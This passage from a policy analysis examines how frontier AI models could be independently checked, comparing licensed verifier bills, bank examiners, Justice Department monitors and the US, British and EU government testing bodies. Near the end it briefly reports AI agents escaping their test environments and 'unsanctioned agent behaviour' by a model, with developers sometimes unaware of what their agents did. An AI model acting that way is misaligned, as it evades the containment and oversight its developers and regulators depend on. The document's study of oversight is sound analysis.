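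The bill leaves most rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write them. The rules must cover an IVO's funding, revenue, staff and leadership, and she could license only applicants that had shown their independence from the AI industry. She would have to decide whether this requirement excludes a nonprofit that accepts free tokens from developers or employs their former staff. A very strict rule could disqualify most people who know how to do the work.

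The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, and what threatens their independence. This is a useful check because the GAO answers to Congress rather than the Commerce Department.

Rep. Trahan has since revised the bill. The clauses described here come from the July text, which would also have stopped states from imposing their own audit requirements on AI developers. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* named the Illinois act among the laws this ban targeted. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the revised version would not override stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards.

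### The idea of licensed verifiers

The IVO model comes from "regulatory markets", an academic proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) argues that legislatures lack the expertise to turn public demands into technical rules, while self-regulation does not make companies accountable to the public. Under the proposal, a government sets the outcomes it wants and requires companies to buy oversight from private regulators, which compete to find better ways of achieving them. Hadfield later advised on California's November report.

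Fathom, a nonprofit co-founded by Andrew Freedman, has promoted the model to legislators. It sponsored SB 813, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), and it supports the FRONTIER Act. Fathom praises the federal bill for setting one public standard without fixing a single testing method in law. Competing verifiers could improve their methods as the science changes, and the government could revoke the licence of any whose work proved inadequate.

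This is a strong argument for letting verifiers choose their own methods. AI models change every few months, so a law that prescribed particular tests would soon be out of date. A government office might also struggle to hire enough specialists. But the argument does not depend on developers choosing their verifiers. Verifiers could compete for licences, or for a larger share of the work, while a public body assigned them to developers. The US Senate's abandoned plan for credit rating agencies would have assigned work in a similar way, taking past performance into account.

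### Would developers choose lenient verifiers?

The main objection to IVOs is that developers will favour the most lenient one, as banks did with rating agencies before 2008 and Gujarat's factories did with pollution auditors.

The objection applies fully to the Illinois act. An auditor can meet every rule on competence and financial interests and still be too lenient with the client, and no licensing body reviews its work. Publication helps a little because customers and journalists may notice a weak report, but they will see only what the developer leaves in the published version. The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act has the same weakness.

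California's laws do somewhat better. Under its procedures for ending an IVO's designation, the agency must consider departures from appropriate standards and conduct that calls the IVO's competence or objectivity into question. Consistent leniency might count as either, but the agency does not receive the audit reports, so it would have to learn of the leniency some other way. For now the danger is limited, because no developer has to use an IVO and certification brings only a small legal advantage. The danger would grow if a later law made IVOs compulsory without changing who selects them.

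Among the texts that let developers choose their verifier, the FRONTIER Act best protects the verifier's independence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified proved to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer had ignored it. This gives an IVO a good reason to record its concerns in writing.

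The worked example for company auditors put the value of a client at $10.5 million and the cost of an adverse report at $3.8 million. Suppose the same figures apply to an IVO, and that issuing a false clean report carries a 10% chance of being discovered and losing its licence. With one such client, the IVO's expected loss from leniency is about $1.1 million, which is less than the cost of an adverse report, so leniency is more profitable. With four such clients, the expected loss is $4.2 million, so honesty is slightly more profitable. If the chance of discovery falls to 5%, leniency is more profitable even with four clients.

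Few companies meet the bill's thresholds for very large developers, so many IVOs would probably have only one or two of these clients. A bad verdict could also go undiscovered for a long time, because a model with poor safeguards may never cause a catastrophe. The threat of revocation would therefore work much better if someone checked the IVOs' findings. The Under Secretary could order a second assessment to reproduce the first, much like Gujarat's back-checks. But the bill doesn't require this, and an official with a small budget might rarely do so. Requiring her to repeat a random share of assessments would be better.

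Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs, because the bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over catastrophes involving models it has assessed. The only exception is where the IVO's willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A small nonprofit could not insure itself against a disaster that costs billions of dollars, so without immunity there might be no applicants for a licence. But the threat of lawsuits is a large part of what keeps financial auditors honest, and removing it makes the licence matter even more.

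Defenders of IVOs can also point out that, with so few large developers, a suspicious change of verifier would be hard to hide. The developer's response to each report must name its IVO, so the Under Secretary would at least notice a switch. She would not necessarily learn the reason, and the developer could always say that the new firm had better methods, which might be true in a young field.

California's experts have suggested that the state could assign verifiers. This would directly address the objection, but verifiers would then have to worry about what the state wanted to hear.

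### Depending on the government that grants the licence

An IVO loses one client if a developer drops it, but it loses all of them if the government revokes its licence. This power is a safeguard if officials care about safety, but officials who don't want to hear that a favoured company's models are unsafe could misuse it. Such misuse is easy to imagine, because governments buy AI from these companies and want their own country to lead in the technology.

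In the U.S. House of Representatives bill as introduced, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, and no clause gives the Under Secretary a fixed term or protection from dismissal. A president unhappy with an IVO could therefore pressure the Under Secretary through the Secretary. Some grounds for revoking a licence, such as a materially misleading application, are fairly objective, but others leave a lot to judgment. For example, the Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if new technology had made the IVO's methods obsolete, and AI changes so quickly that someone could argue this about almost any method within a year. Expert panels would advise on granting and revoking licences, but the bill does not require the Under Secretary to follow their advice.

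The bill protects developers from this kind of pressure better than it protects IVOs. A developer facing an emergency order could get an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The licensing clauses give IVOs no similar protection. General administrative law would usually entitle an IVO to notice and a chance to comply before it lost its licence, and it could sue, but a small organisation might run out of money before it won. California's register has a better rule, because AB 1405 itself guarantees notice and a chance to contest removal.

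An administration could keep the IVO requirement from taking effect without revoking anything. Very large developers would need an IVO only from one year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with the capacity to do the work, so if she licensed none, the requirement would never begin. This would not break the law or require Congress to weaken it. The GAO's annual report would reveal the lack of licensed IVOs but could not fix it. The yearly audits would still go ahead because they start on a fixed date, and Congress could give the IVO requirement a fixed date too.

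The Under Secretary could also narrow the scheme's coverage by raising the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but the bill does not let her lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, some could fall outside the law, and she would need Congress to cover them again.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a regulatory framework without licences. It would require developers to regularly engage an evaluator that has no financial interest in them. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted risk report and the most capable models. It could also publish its views on the developer's redactions and conduct during the review, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. These publication rights are broader than any the FRONTIER Act gives an IVO.

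In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would not have required evaluators to have a licence. TNW's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of that provision was imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

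One advantage of not licensing evaluators is that a hostile government has no licence to revoke. But there is also no way to remove a lenient evaluator, and developers have more evaluators to choose from. Lenient evaluators seem a more pressing risk than government interference, because every developer has a reason to prefer them every year, while a government would have to decide to interfere. It would still be wise to make interference difficult, for example by requiring officials to publish their reasons for revoking a licence and to let the IVO deliver any unfinished report first.

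Preserving state law also helps. The Illinois act lets a developer comply by following federal rules instead, but only if the state has designated those rules as at least equally strict, including on independent audits. If the federal rules later became too weak, the state would have to update its guidance. Developers would then still face an audit in Illinois even if a federal administration stopped licensing IVOs, provided that Congress kept its promise not to override stronger state laws.

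## Government-appointed monitors inside companies

California's experts suggested that the state could choose each AI developer's auditor. A government can also send its own staff into a company, as American bank regulators have done for decades. Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent when he invited embedded evaluators into Anthropic, but banks do not invite their examiners and cannot make them leave.

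### Resident examiners at large banks

Two federal agencies do most of the monitoring inside the largest American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines national banks, and the Federal Reserve examines the companies that own them, mostly through staff at its twelve regional Reserve Banks. Each agency assigns a permanent team to each very large bank, and for years many examiners had desks in the bank's offices.

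The agency hires the examiners, sets their pay and decides which bank they examine. Banks pay much of the cost, but this gives them no leverage. The OCC charges every national bank a compulsory fee based mainly on its size, and adds a surcharge if the bank is in poor condition. The Federal Reserve pays its examiners from its own income.

Federal law lets an OCC examiner look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A 2006 statute also lets banks give examiners legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. Anthropic restricts what METR can do with such material, and Congress could remove one reason for these restrictions by giving AI developers the same protection.

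Other rules are meant to keep examiners from getting too close to the banks they examine. The OCC replaces the head of a large bank's examination team after at most five years. An examiner who takes a loan or gift from a bank they examine commits a crime, with exceptions for things like ordinary credit cards. Senior examiners have to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined. Congress added that rule in 2004, after the OCC's former lead examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington went to work there.

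When examiners find a problem, they can respond in stages:

1. They send the bank a written finding and expect it to fix the problem by a deadline.
2. They lower the bank's confidential rating, which can stop it from buying other companies.
3. They negotiate a confidential agreement in which the bank promises specific changes.
4. The agency issues a public order, which can include fines or a limit on growth.
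5. In the worst cases, the bank can lose its charter or its deposit insurance.

The public usually learns nothing before the fourth stage, because examination reports and ratings are secret. A bank examiner who published a critical report could go to prison. METR, by contrast, can publish a critical report on Anthropic but cannot order the company to do anything.

### The dismissal of Carmen Segarra

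Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in October 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs, where she reviewed how the firm handled conflicts of interest. In one deal, Goldman had advised the energy company El Paso on its sale to Kinder Morgan while owning a large stake in Kinder Morgan. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide conflicts policy that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change this finding and dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused.

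Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014. In one, the Fed's senior supervisor at Goldman called a deal with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". His team raised only mild questions when it met Goldman's staff to discuss the deal. The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit without deciding who was right. The whistleblower statute she relied on covers violations of a law or regulation, and the judge held that the Federal Reserve's guidance was neither.

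Segarra's own employer, the New York Fed, dismissed her. Goldman had no power to do so, and no public evidence shows that it asked anyone to. The law protects the agency's right to be in the bank, but examiners still answer to superiors who may want to avoid conflict with the bank. In 2009 David Beim, a Columbia University professor, reviewed the New York Fed's supervision at its request and found staff who deferred to banks and feared contradicting their bosses. Part of the reason for the deference may be practical, since even an examiner who can question people under oath learns faster from people who want to help.

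Working inside the bank may make this worse. After a panel that included foreign supervisors reviewed its methods in 2013, the OCC decided to move some resident examiners out of banks' offices. AI companies and evaluators are now moving toward having evaluators work inside the companies, for the good reason that an evaluator who visits twice a year will miss most of what happens.

### The bank failures of 2023

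Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed on 10 March 2023 and Signature Bank in New York two days later. Supervisors' lack of access does not explain either failure. The Federal Reserve's review of SVB, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, found that examiners had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the number at comparable banks. Supervisors began preparing a stronger measure in 2022 but had not issued it.

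Barr's review partly blamed a change in the Federal Reserve's approach after 2018. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion, though no written policy required this. If that account is right, new leadership made examiners more cautious without changing their legal powers. But the Federal Reserve was investigating itself, and Barr was assessing a change that happened under his predecessor. Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, later called for an independent outside review.

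The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examined its own supervision of Signature and mainly blamed the bank's management, but it admitted that it should have acted sooner and more forcefully. It had struggled to staff the team. Since 2020, about 40% of the posts in its New York group for large banks had been vacant or filled by temporary staff.

These cases show that examiners whom banks cannot dismiss can still be slow and deferential. They are much weaker evidence on whether banks would be safer with monitors they could dismiss, because nobody can count the failures that examiners prevented. SVB's examiners did at least record 31 problems, without having to worry that the bank would replace them.

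### Monitors under Justice Department settlements

The US Justice Department often settles criminal cases against companies without a trial. In a deferred prosecution agreement, the department files a charge and later drops it if the company keeps its promises. It sometimes also requires the company to accept a corporate monitor, usually a lawyer from private practice, who checks whether the company has changed.

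The department's Criminal Division normally asks the company to propose about three candidates and say which one it prefers. Prosecutors interview them and make a recommendation, which then goes through a selection committee, the head of the division and the Deputy Attorney General's office. If officials reject all the candidates, the company proposes more. The company pays the monitor, typically for about three years, and cannot end the arrangement by itself. The agreement usually lets the department extend or shorten the term. Under a 2023 policy, the company had to promise not to hire the monitor for at least three years after the term ended.

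The committee exists partly because prosecutors had misused, or appeared to misuse, their freedom to choose monitors. In 2007 Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, chose the firm of John Ashcroft, his former boss as attorney general, to monitor Zimmer, a maker of artificial joints. Zimmer expected to pay between $28 million and $52 million for the monitoring. The Justice Department issued rules on selecting monitors in 2008.

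Letting the company nominate candidates brings back a weaker form of the auditor's conflict of interest. A monitor cannot lose the current job by displeasing the company, but lawyers who want future nominations have a reason to avoid a reputation for harshness. Many also work at firms that defend companies against the same prosecutors.

### Boeing

The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to deceive the aviation regulator about the 737 MAX, the model involved in two fatal crashes. The department then made three different deals with the company over who would check its conduct.

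| Deal | Who would check Boeing | Who would choose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Boeing, which reported on its own compliance for three years | Nobody | The department found in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement |
| July 2024 | An independent monitor, for three years | The department, with input from Boeing | A judge rejected the deal in December 2024 |
| May 2025 | A compliance consultant, for two years | Boeing | The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 |

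In 2021 the department argued that Boeing did not need a monitor because the misconduct was not widespread and senior managers had not facilitated it. Two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Prosecutors later concluded that Boeing had failed to set up and enforce the compliance programme it had promised.

Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor. Families of the crash victims argued that the court should choose the monitor, since the department had already let Boeing off once. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal because it told the department to consider diversity in its choice and because he thought it gave the court too small a role. The deal would not even have made following the monitor's advice a condition of Boeing's probation.

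His ruling could have led to a stronger monitor, but a new administration took office before the parties agreed on new terms, and it did not want a guilty plea or an independent monitor. Boeing agreed to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion and hire a consultant. O'Connor thought this did too little to protect passengers, and pointed out that the government was relying on a consultant of Boeing's choice to fix a problem that Boeing had failed to fix alone. He dismissed the charge anyway, because he believed he had no power to make the government prosecute.

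Boeing went from accepting an independent monitor to choosing its own consultant in less than a year because the government changed its mind, even though Boeing never had the right to remove its monitor.

### The 2025 change of policy

The US Justice Department has reversed its general policy on monitors several times. In 2018 it told prosecutors to require one only where there was a clear need. In 2021, under President Biden, it dropped any presumption against monitors. In May 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, told prosecutors to make sure a monitor's benefits outweighed the cost and the burden on the business. Monitors would also have to work within a budget and a cap on fees.

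Around the same time, the division reviewed its existing monitorships and ended several early. Glencore, a mining and trading company, had pleaded guilty in 2022 to bribery and market manipulation. Its two monitors began three-year terms in 2023, but the department ended both terms in March 2025, over a year early.

Ending a monitorship early is sometimes right, because the company may have fixed the problem and a monitor who bills by the hour has no financial incentive to say so. But monitors' reports are usually confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Glencore's monitors thought the work was done.

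### The SAFE AI Act

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would place government monitors inside AI companies. Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy released an outline on 19 November 2026. They published a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, including models deployed only internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead rely on independent verification organizations.

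The evaluators' work could also affect how fast a company improves its models. The draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to set and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. An evaluator checking such limits would need to see research plans, training runs and computing budgets as well as finished models.

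Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises developers "due process" but does not describe how a company could object to an evaluator, a request for access or a blocked release. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a more specific plan from separate talks in the Senate. Under it, the Secretary could send government auditors to test products, and a company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model.

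SVB's experience suggests that the details of due process matter a lot. Delay helps the developer if evaluators must prove a danger while the model is already in use, but hurts the developer if it must wait for an answer before deployment, which gives it good reason to cooperate. The MONITOR Act takes the second approach by requiring approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, gives the Secretary the power to block a model, so a dangerous model might get through if the Secretary did nothing.

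The start dates create another problem. The Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the evaluators arrive with those other measures, the Secretary could at first stop a model but would have nobody inside the company to warn when that was needed. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the 18 months would end on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before President Trump's term ends, so the next administration would decide how seriously to run the scheme.

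It is still a draft, and its sponsors are asking for comments. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports no consensus on what a final bill should include, and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects the Democrats to hold at least 250 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even a united Democratic Party would therefore need about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor.

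### The companies' objections

AI companies have reasonable grounds to fear monitors they cannot remove. A Justice Department monitor leaves after a few years, but government evaluators might stay indefinitely. They would also see a developer's most valuable secrets. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American companies' model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Each additional person with access increases the risk of theft. Vetting and secure equipment would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

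Apple also complained about cost and intrusion after a court found in 2013 that it had conspired to raise the price of e-books. The judge appointed Michael Bromwich, a former Justice Department inspector general, to monitor Apple's antitrust compliance for two years. Apple objected to his rate of $1,100 an hour, his first bill of $138,432 for two weeks' work, and his requests to interview senior executives. The courts kept him on, though an appeals court stressed that he had to stay within his assigned task. Bromwich complained that Apple obstructed him.

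That case is a stronger argument for limiting a monitor's task and fees than for letting the company remove the monitor. Congress could pay AI evaluators fixed salaries, so that none earned more by staying longer, and let a court settle disputes over scope within days. A few dozen evaluators would cost the largest developers little compared with training models. Delay could cost them much more, especially if a foreign rival faced no such tests.

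### How a government can weaken its own monitors

Placing evaluators inside the Commerce Department would protect them from AI companies but expose them to a president who wanted less scrutiny. Bank supervision offers recent examples. In February 2025 the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which checks how banks treat their customers, ordered staff to stop all examinations, although Congress had not repealed the law requiring them. Later that year the Federal Reserve planned to cut its Washington supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026.

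In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (May 2026) argued that government review would be no better than trusting company executives if officials designed it together with the companies under review. That goes too far, because an official who answers to voters and cannot own shares in the company is still a better judge than the company itself. But Hatheway is right to warn about staff, since most of the people able to evaluate the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. Government evaluators would often come from those companies and might hope to go back, so the one-year wait before senior bank examiners can join a bank they examined would be a sensible minimum.

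A monitor's funding could give it some protection. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal to license AI companies roughly as the government licenses national banks. Fees from the companies would fund a new authority, so Congress could not weaken it by refusing a yearly budget. Each company's charter would need approval again every ten years. This reverses the usual problem with renewal, because the company's permission to operate would expire rather than the monitor's mandate. But Congress would approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and those companies could lobby it.

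The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau already gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than from yearly votes in Congress, so fees would not have saved its examinations. A president can also replace the people in charge, and Congress is less able to prevent this after the Supreme Court's June ruling on the Federal Trade Commission. Congress could still require a minimum number of evaluators at each company and make them send their reports to Congress and the Secretary at the same time. An administration could break those rules too, but it would have trouble doing so without being noticed.

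Private auditors could provide a second check. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, so many may have one long before any government evaluator arrives. Congress could require developers to keep both. A developer can dismiss its auditor and a president can withdraw the government's evaluators, but either would have to consider what the remaining monitor might report.

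## Government AI evaluators in the United States, Britain and the European Union

While Congress debates whether to put government evaluators inside AI companies, three public bodies already test advanced models or can demand access to them. They are a small centre in the US Commerce Department, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises advanced models under the EU's AI Act.

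| Body | Legal basis | If a developer refuses access | If the government loses interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| American centre | Executive decision, with money from Congress | No penalty | The executive can replace its head, stop its publications or move its staff |
| AISI | Executive decision | No penalty | Ministers can shrink or close it |
| AI Office | AI Act | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Its powers stay in force, but it can leave them unused |

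### The American centre

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency that writes technical standards. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and refocused it on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on testing foreign models. He also asked it to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation, which makes it partly an advocate for the companies it tests. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

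Developers have voluntarily given the centre a lot of access. In May 2026 CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which testers need in order to see what a model can do. But Hatheway points out that the centre describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government rather than as an independent evaluator.

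No statute sets out the centre's duties. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies had any legal obligation to listen to the centre. Congress has given it $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Legislators evidently want it to exist, but the funding doesn't protect its director or its right to publish.

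The Trump administration used this freedom repeatedly in 2026. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked for Anthropic, which the administration disliked. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the new testing agreements without explanation, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

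The testing continued but seems to have had little influence. In June the administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The centre had apparently tested the technology only days earlier, but Transformer attributes the decision to a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials onto its own staff. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that critics feared the centre might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring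 it influence and money. That hope is understandable, since the White House had made the important decisions that spring. But Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported that Trump dismissed Cairncross in November, and a centre that relies on powerful officials for its influence has to rebuild that influence whenever one of them leaves.

A developer could legally refuse to cooperate with the centre, but refusing might still hurt its business. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Any developer that needs the White House's approval to reach its customers has a strong reason to cooperate. However, that pressure depends on officials' discretion, and they could just as easily excuse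 a company they liked.

A bill in Congress, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law, making it harder to abolish, and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million, and Kratsios has told Congress that the centre struggles to recruit experts who could earn far more in the private sector. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, but its supporters will have to reintroduce it unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January.

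### Britain's institute and the September refusals

Britain's institute also began without legislation. Ministers created it shortly before the November 2023 AI safety summit and renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, the institute had just over 30 staff in London when it announced an office in San Francisco, close to AI developers. Its yearly budget is now around $80 million, eight times what Congress gives the American centre, according to AP.

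AISI has no regulatory powers either, so it depends on developers wanting its help. Its expertise gives them good reason to want it. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered and none from the American centre. A developer that shuts AISI out loses free work by some of the best testers available, and may learn of the same flaws only when an attacker exploits them.

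Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI had recently published a post about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, which might suggest retaliation, but Anthropic said no organisation outside the United States had access to the new model. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra a week earlier.

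A better explanation came later that month, when Politico reported that the National Cyber Director's office had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official who said this was policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models.

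Even a short delay in giving AISI a model can defeat the purpose of testing before release. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two GPT-6 models on 22 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. If AISI receives a model after the public does, it can still report flaws, but it can no longer influence the decision to release it.

Britain recovered its access by lobbying. On 12 October AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he said a summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports his warning that a country relying on "someone else's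 technology" has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

A British law requiring access would have been of limited help. Britain could have used it to punish Anthropic for selling an untested model there, but Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain.

### What the AI Office can demand

The EU has such a law, the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models. These models can perform many tasks, and other companies build them into their products. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the rules apply to any provider that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

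If a developer does not cooperate, the Commission can escalate:

1. Under article 91, it requests documents or information. It must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.
2. Under article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Article 92* confirms that it can appoint independent experts for this and request access to the model, including its source code.
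3. Under article 93, it can ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under article 101, it can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores any of these requests. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum for refusing access to a model as for breaking the Act's other rules on such models.

This lets the AI Office respond to refusal in a way that neither AISI nor the American centre can. A draft of the procedural rules also covered model weights and the computers that host them, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

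The office has narrower powers to interview people and inspect premises. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* ties these powers to AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model, and not to general-purpose models themselves. An investigation into how a developer trains or monitors a model may therefore depend heavily on documents the developer chooses to write.

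### The scientific panel and the Code of Practice

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who took up their posts on 1 June 2026, can prompt the AI Office to act. If they see a concrete risk from a model, they can issue a "qualified alert", which gives the Commission grounds to investigate. A third of the members together can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, TNW reports. At least 80% of members must come from the EU or closely associated European countries, so the US government cannot easily recall them.

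The Commission still appoints the panel's members for two-year terms and decides whether to renew them. It also doesn't have to act on the panel's alerts. The panel would be stronger if the Commission had to publish its reasons whenever it declined to investigate.

Developers' own duty to use outside evaluators comes mainly from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, and when the company failed to find a qualified evaluator despite looking early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days.

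The Code also asks companies to give outside evaluators free access after release, including to versions with few safeguards. Companies promise not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who test responsibly and publish their findings. This protects evaluators better than most private contracts do, but the developer still chooses who tests its model before release and whether to invite them back. The exception for companies that search for an evaluator and don't find one could also become important, because there are so few evaluators.

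Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed nothing (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, has described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act. The Act itself requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but its preamble allows the testing to be internal or external. A company outside the Code could therefore argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

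### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission sent its first requests for information under article 91 on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. About ten companies with the most advanced models got questions about safety, including their use of outside evaluators, and about 20 others got questions about copyright and training data. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so he saw the requests from the companies' side.

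Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the Commission also sent guidance on how developers should carry out external evaluations. If that guidance specifies how much time and access evaluators need, it could strengthen their position in negotiations they now conduct alone.

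On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. Both companies had told the Commission about their July incidents before making them public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). But Virkkunen admitted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some other cases from the press. She said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

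That admission is a good reason to use article 92, because a developer can't report an incident it has missed. In November, however, Virkkunen spoke of investigations only as a possibility. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI had told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Beginning with questions makes sense, and the AI Office had only just gained another 38 staff. But if the office is still only asking questions next summer, developers may reasonably conclude that it doesn't intend to inspect their models.

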